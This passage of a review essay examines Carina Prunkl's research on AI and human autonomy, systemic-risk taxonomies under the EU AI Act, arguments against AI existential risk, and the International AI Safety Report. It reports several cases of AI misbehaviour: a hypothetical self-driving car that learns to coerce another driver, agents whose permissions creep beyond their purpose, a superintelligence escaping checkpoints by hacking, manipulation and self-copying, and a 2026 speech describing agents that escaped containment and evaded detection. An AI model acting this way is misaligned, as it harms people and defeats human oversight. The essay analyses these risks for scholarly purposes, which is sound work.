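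Her example of an agent is a hypothetical case from El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017). Two self-driving cars are travelling along a narrow lane where overtaking is impossible. Adam, in front, is nervous and keeps braking, which delays Beatrix behind him, but he does not dare to brake when her car is close. Beatrix's car, which has learned by trial and error to arrive as quickly as possible, discovers that it can stop him from braking by driving right up to his bumper, although nobody told it to coerce him. A rule about what people may use such cars for would not have prevented this, so engineers would have to make the learning process itself safer.

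YouTube's recommendation system is a mixture of tool and agent. The company wanted to show relevant videos and used watch time as a stand-in for relevance. The algorithm learned to recommend increasingly extreme and conspiratorial videos because they kept people watching. The programmers had not chosen those videos and probably had not wanted this result, but the company profited from it and tolerated it. Prunkl concludes that tool and agent are two aspects of a system's use, and that one system can need both restrictions on use and technical safeguards.

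### Does system autonomy reduce human autonomy?

Engineers call a system autonomous if it operates without human control or supervision. Some people fear that the more of this autonomy machines have, the less will remain for humans. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, warned that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy". In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, Prunkl argued that there is no inherent trade-off. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

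1. Human autonomy requires authenticity and agency. System autonomy is only the ability to operate without human control, so it is a different property and not something a person can hand over.
2. AI systems can harm authenticity, for example with manipulative content, or support it, for example by helping doctors overcome biases. Which of these happens depends on a system's design and use, not on its autonomy.
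3. Delegating a task does not in itself reduce agency. Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he wants. Nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he buys, so she has not given up her autonomy.
4. The same is true of delegating a task to an AI system, as long as the person does so voluntarily and with informed consent.
5. Depending on something does not in itself reduce agency either. If Sarah really has no time to shop, she depends on John, but everyone depends on other people and on things like electricity. What matters is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible.
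6. AI systems harm agency when they restrict important freedoms and opportunities, for example by refusing someone a loan. Whether they do so autonomously is secondary.
7. So there is no inherent trade-off between system autonomy and either part of human autonomy.

Prunkl concedes that autonomous systems can harm people's autonomy and that the risks to agency may grow as AI spreads. She denies only that the harm comes from system autonomy as such.

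The fifth step is the weakest. It starts with whether Sarah acts voluntarily when she has no alternative, but ends with the different question of whether her dependence is morally defensible, with no way to tell. For example, a patient's dependence on a ventilator is entirely defensible but still leaves her with very little choice.

Floridi and Cowls are closer to Prunkl than the quotation suggests. They described a risk, not a necessity, and proposed that people decide which decisions to delegate. Prunkl cites this proposal with some sympathy, but points out that "people" could mean users, operators or all citizens, with very different consequences for design. Floridi and Cowls also wanted every delegation to remain reversible, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot. Prunkl notes this requirement but doesn't add it to her own conditions. Reversibility is easy to overlook in her example,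 because Sarah can always do her own shopping the following week.

Suppose instead that Sarah lets an AI agent handle her shopping, then her bills, then her correspondence, agreeing to each step. Two years later her bank deals only with agents and she no longer understands her own finances. As *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) puts it, "Each act of delegation is small; the aggregate is a transfer of agency". Her consent may not cover everything the agent does. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a common failure of such systems is that permissions granted for one purpose gradually extend to others. She may still have to approve important actions, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests for approval stop checking them properly.

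Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, doubts that delegating decisions to very capable AI would be a real choice. If AI made better decisions than people in every area of life, they could either keep deciding and live worse, or give up deciding. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court hands a person's decisions to a guardian, and he thinks it would happen even if the AI acted only in our best interests. But people can follow better advice freely, as they do when they take a doctor's advice. Krook is more convincing when he predicts that institutions will come to resist human decisions, because people can't choose to decide for themselves if employers, banks and courts will deal only with AI.

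None of this quite refutes Prunkl. Krook worries about how capable AI is, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set a system's autonomy separately from its capability, for instance by making a very capable agent consult its user before each action. An AI that only gave advice could produce Krook's world if everyone followed it. The trade-off does return if autonomy is defined differently, as in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which calls an agent autonomous only when nobody retains authority over it. People have by definition lost control of such an agent.

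Two other objections are more serious. The first concerns delegation, which Prunkl discusses only under agency. A speech published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2026) describes people who let AI help further and further up their chain of judgement, until they have switched on "autocomplete for life". Sarah let John choose the groceries, but someone who lets an assistant suggest what to want from her career has a problem with authenticity. The second objection is to Prunkl's sixth step. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when a person's life or liberty is at stake, even the right decision can be an injustice if a machine makes it, because human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for it. If so, whether a system decides alone is not always secondary, although the wrong here may be to a person's dignity and not to her autonomy.

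Prunkl is right that people don't necessarily become less autonomous as machines become more autonomous. But that does little to help someone designing an AI assistant in 2026, who needs to know whether users can still take a task back and whether they would notice if they couldn't.

### Whose autonomy?

Alfrink (2025), in *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, begins with Prunkl's two dimensions and then lists faults in common approaches to autonomy in AI. These approaches focus on individuals and neglect collective self-government, treat one understanding of autonomy as universal, and can let majority norms dominate. He also suspects that calling computers autonomous may change what people think it means for a human to be autonomous. Prunkl had similarly complained that this way of talking makes it sound as if people could "hand over" their autonomy to machines.

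The point about collectives is a fair criticism of her account. If a town council buys a planning system that only the vendor understands, every resident may still have authentic beliefs and plenty of options in her own life, but the town can no longer really decide what to build. Prunkl's two policy questions are about individuals, and neither clearly covers this case. The omission is odd because the word "autonomy" originally described the self-government of Greek city-states, as *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) points out. A similar problem arises in families. Participants in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) worried that parents might lose some of their agency if AI took over helping with homework.

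The cultural criticism applies more to the guidelines Prunkl analysed. BMJ's *Confucian-inspired global bioethics* (2025) criticises international guidance on AI for leaning Western and neglecting relationships, which matter more in Confucian-influenced approaches. Floridi and Cowls admitted that the principles they compared came from Western democracies or global initiatives, and that the result would benefit from other perspectives. Prunkl describes autonomy as a core value of Western society in particular. She also draws on relational accounts of autonomy, which start from the fact that people depend on each other, so she does not picture people as isolated choosers. But she does not ask whether a society that gives families a larger say in medical decisions, for example, would draw the same line between influence and distortion.

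### Measuring autonomy

Prunkl thinks autonomy is harder to measure than fairness. Once developers have picked a definition of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups, they can check whether an algorithm meets it. There is no comparable test of whether a design is good for autonomy. The concept has several parts, it varies with context, and on Christman's account it depends partly on the person's own experience. Prunkl therefore argues that to tell whether a system manipulates its users, someone has to find out whether they endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect, because just watching what they do is not enough.

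She suggests learning from fairness researchers, who developed many imperfect measures for different situations instead of waiting for a perfect one. She also wants the people affected by AI to have more say in its development. She points to self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which treats autonomy as a basic need and already has empirical measures for it.

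Researchers have begun to work in this way. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI job interviewers, drew on the theory to ask participants whether certain features made them feel more in control. In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, An (2025) plans to adapt existing scales for older people who use AI agents.

However, people can feel in control without being in control. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, lists the manipulation of perceived autonomy among researchers' concerns. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes a theoretical end point, "preference inversion", at which a person prefers to delegate a task, can no longer do it herself and denies that she has lost anything. Because she still feels in control, she would score very highly on a questionnaire about autonomy.

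Self-reports therefore need to be checked against other evidence. A researcher could show users the options a recommender system had hidden and ask again what they prefer, or take the AI away for a day and see what they can still do. Agency looks easier to measure, because researchers can count how many people a lending system turns down and how many of them can appeal, and can time how long it takes to cancel an AI agent's permissions.

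## Systemic risk, existential risk and the International AI Safety Report (2024–2026)

From 2024 Prunkl also worked in larger teams on the harms that general-purpose AI could do to whole societies. General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Union had just passed the AI Act, which places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but researchers had no systematic list of the dangers the term might cover.

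### Systemic risk in the AI Act and in the literature

In finance, systemic risk usually means the danger that connected failures bring down a whole financial system. The AI Act uses the term differently, as Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues pointed out in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which Prunkl co-wrote. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

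- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model.

The first condition excludes harm from software that does only one job, because such software is not a general-purpose model. If every lender in a country used the same unfair credit-scoring software, the damage might last for decades, but it would not be a systemic risk under the Act. It might be one if the lenders all used the same advanced language model to judge applicants.

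Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's definition but summarised it more loosely, as "large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies". They then looked for academic work on such threats from any kind of AI. In a trial, about 25% of results were relevant when they searched for fixed phrases, such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal harm", compared with 13% when they searched for separate words, such as "systemic" and "risk", so they used the phrases. The full search of three databases found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers each screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents, and they kept 86 after a closer check.

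From these 86 they drew up 13 categories of risk. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a much shorter list. The Code is voluntary and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, according to a statement by its chairs in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that companies following the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The matches in the table are approximate. Prunkl also co-wrote a 2025 paper on robustness standards under the AI Act.

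| Category in the taxonomy | What it covers | Nearest of the Code's four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI that acts against human interests | Loss of control |
| Democracy | Erosion of democratic processes and trust in institutions | Harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination | Large-scale bias and inequality | None |
| Economy | Job losses, wealth inequality, financial instability | None |
| Environment | Climate change and pollution | None |
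| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violations of rights and freedoms | None |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight | None |
| Harms to non-humans | Harm to animals, and AI that can suffer | None |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and knowledge | Harmful manipulation |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships | None |
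| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power | None |
| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races, geopolitical instability | Cyber offence |
| Warfare | AI's effects on weapons of mass destruction | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |

Eight of the 13 categories have no counterpart among the four. Companies still have to look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code's wider list includes fundamental rights and societal well-being. But a company has more room to decide which of these apply to its model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists features that the Code suggests for making this choice, including high speed, dependence on advanced capabilities and difficulty of reversal. Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks usually build up gradually, more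 like climate change than a sudden accident. Such slow harms may be hard to reverse, but they would fit the speed criterion poorly.

One practical argument for the short list is that a company can test a model before release to see whether it helps people make a pathogen, but no laboratory test will show whether the model will concentrate political power over the next ten years.

The taxonomy also covers 50 sources of risk. One is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions rely on the same model and so share its faults. The lenders' language model could do nationwide damage in this way. Other sources are races between developers, AI systems too opaque for anyone to predict, financial trading by AI, and the outsourcing of data labelling to poor countries. Several overlap, such as "indifference to human values" and objectives "misaligned with human intentions". Human autonomy is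 not one of the 13 categories, and the source called "autonomy risk" is about the autonomy of AI systems. Some threats to human autonomy do appear among the sources, such as people's tendency to trust automated answers too much.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledged that they had searched only three databases, included many documents that were not peer reviewed, and sorted the risks after a rapid reading, with a more thorough one still under way. They also took no position on whether any of the risks was plausible. One of the 86 documents is about the danger of finding alien AI while searching for extraterrestrial intelligence, and the list of categories does not show how many documents support each one. The search would also have missed an article on surveillance or inequality that never used a phrase like "societal risk". The taxonomy is useful as a checklist of what academics have worried about,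 but a regulator cannot use it to decide which worries deserve the most money.

### Three arguments against worrying about existential risk

Uuk and colleagues excluded a paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that criticises the case for existential risk from AI, on the grounds that it "did not discuss risks". A few months later, another team that included Uuk and Prunkl cited the same paper as a rare example of academic criticism. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews, restated them as premises and conclusions, and assessed them. The journal version is in the March 2026 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*. By then there was more academic work on the subject, including *AI going rogue?* by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), which reviews the tacit assumptions behind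 existential risk from AI.

Swoboda and colleagues took existential risk to mean mainly human extinction, because most public debate is about extinction. This is narrower than the usual philosophical definition, which also includes outcomes such as permanent worldwide tyranny.

The first objection is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI does today. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument, such talk distracts people through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they considered whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

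Swoboda and colleagues were mostly unconvinced by the distraction claim, concluding that it "lacks empirical support". Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT explained both the investment and the worry. They argued that executives are prominent in most policy debates because they are powerful, and that those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

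They showed that the claim is unproven but did not show that it is false. Most of their evidence on the overall trend comes from one blog post by Erich Grunewald, which used Google searches and the funding of AI ethics groups. Attention to present harms could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. They also conceded that there may be some distraction and some real trade-offs, for example over whether to spend effort removing bias from training data. Whittlestone's worry in 2023 about British policy discussions also counts in favour of the objection.

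The second objection, the argument from human frailty, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailties, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing those frailties.
3. There are good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

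Swoboda and colleagues doubted the first step because separate research groups might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender could call their lack of coordination a frailty, but then every harm from technology would count as frailty, making the premise trivial. Swoboda and colleagues also doubted the last step. Finding out which frailties matter most may require studying takeover scenarios, and people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough, especially if humanity gets only one chance.

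These are good objections to the argument as stated, but they don't refute a more modest version. A critic could say that the next grant should go towards restraining reckless companies and malicious users, because that would help whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues replied in a footnote that anyone who thinks doing both is too expensive needs to show that it is. But every funder has a limited budget, so people who want money for work on takeover scenarios also have to justify it.

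The third objection is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others say that people could refuse to automate the whole economy, keep AI away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues thought the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence were nearly worthless, since such a system could hack its way to weapons, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers. They thought stopping beforehand was more promising, but it would require people to recognise the danger and cooperate. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading company paused. (The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, published the letter.)

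This argument draws too sharp a line between before and after. A superintelligence that by definition outdoes humans at nearly everything could get past the later checkpoints. But there may be a long period in which AI systems are dangerous and people can still beat them, and checkpoints would be most useful then. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). His account supports the doubts about containment, although people did find out what the agents had done and could still respond.

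Swoboda and colleagues concluded that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to dismiss existential risk. That seems right for the versions they examined, but it does not show that the risk is large, since a position can be wrong even if three popular arguments against it fail.

### The International AI Safety Report

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments asked for a shared scientific review of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Prunkl and Stephen Clare were the lead writers of the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts. Between the two editions, they also led the writing of two shorter reports, the *First Key Update* (2025), on capabilities and risks, and the *Second Key Update* (2025),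 on safeguards. No further update seems to have followed by June 2026, when the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Second key update* still listed two.

The Report makes no policy recommendations, and its disclaimer states that it need not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or any government, so it can't be taken as a statement of Prunkl's opinions. An opinion piece from October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, comes closer, though she wrote it with Bengio and Clare. They wrote that AI capabilities "are more likely to continue improving than to plateau", and wondered whether society's ability to evaluate and govern AI would grow with them. In 2026 Prunkl also discussed the Report, including lost skills and AI companions, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluation Science Can't Keep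 Up*.

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition, in 2025, had included. Anyone who thinks advanced AI distracts from present harms could cite this omission. Bengio and colleagues explained that they wanted to complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. The panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, does cover human rights and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

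The Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This third meaning of "systemic" differs from the EU's. The Report classes loss of control as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use, while the Code of Practice classes loss of control as a systemic risk. The Report's chapter on systemic risks covers only labour markets and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on total employment in Denmark or the United States, but several studies showed falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

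The Report's capability figures date from early 2026. At that time AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The First Key Update gave a figure of just over two hours on a more lenient measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, has since reported that models are rapidly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The Report's judgement that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control also predates Bengio's speech to the Security Council by seven months.

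### What the Report found about human autonomy

The Report's section on autonomy starts with a definition close to Prunkl's, describing autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that involves both authenticity and agency, her two dimensions from 2022. The main change is that competence, the ability to understand, plan and control oneself, now supports both dimensions. This improves on Prunkl's own articles, which had not settled where competence belongs. The Report does not identify who drafted the section, so the change may not have been hers.

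Much of the evidence is about competence. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they started using it. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether this means six percentage points or 6% of the original rate, which could be very different. As they describe it, the study compared the doctors before and after, so other changes during those months might have contributed. In a study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking, apparently because they handed more of their thinking to the tools. But people who dislike thinking hard may also be keener on AI, and a questionnaire measures how people see themselves.

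A larger experiment tested automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated answers. Researchers randomly assigned 2,784 participants to versions of a labelling task in which an AI system made suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer. The finding about effort is stronger because researchers can randomly assign effort but not attitudes. It also suggests a simple remedy, making it as easy to correct the AI as to accept its answer.

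The evidence on authenticity is weaker. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the chatbot suggested, an influence similar to what Prunkl had worried about in recommender systems. Other studies looked at AI companions, which are chatbots designed to engage people emotionally. Some have tens of millions of users. Several studies linked heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, others found that chatbots made people less lonely, and at least one found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out companions, so a link with loneliness does not show which came first. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were fun and curiosity.

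OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07%, or about 490,000, showed signs of psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the problems, since any group of that size will include many people who are already ill. Bengio and colleagues likewise found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, though chatbots might worsen delusions in vulnerable people.

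The Report gives agency much less attention than Prunkl's own work did. Its autonomy section is mostly about how AI affects users' thinking. It barely covers the external restrictions she listed in 2022, such as surveillance, and mentions only briefly that AI can influence what institutions decide about people. It therefore has little on cases such as a bank's software wrongly refusing someone a loan. This may be because the Report's scope was narrower and excluded subjects such as bias and privacy.

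The Report's proposed remedies include teaching people to use AI well and running "reliance drills", in which an employer checks whether staff notice when an AI system is wrong. Bengio and colleagues admit that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so rules that make them practise without it would remove part of the benefit.

They also describe large gaps in the evidence. Researchers do not agree on how to define autonomy when people interact with AI, companies share little data on how people use chatbots, and few studies have followed users for long. There is even less evidence about effects on society as a whole. Some researchers fear that weaker judgement in many individuals could cause wider harm, for example by leaving too few people able to oversee AI in hospitals or power grids. Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say that methods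 for detecting them are lacking. The chapter classes the loss of autonomy as a systemic risk, but nearly all of its evidence is about individual users.
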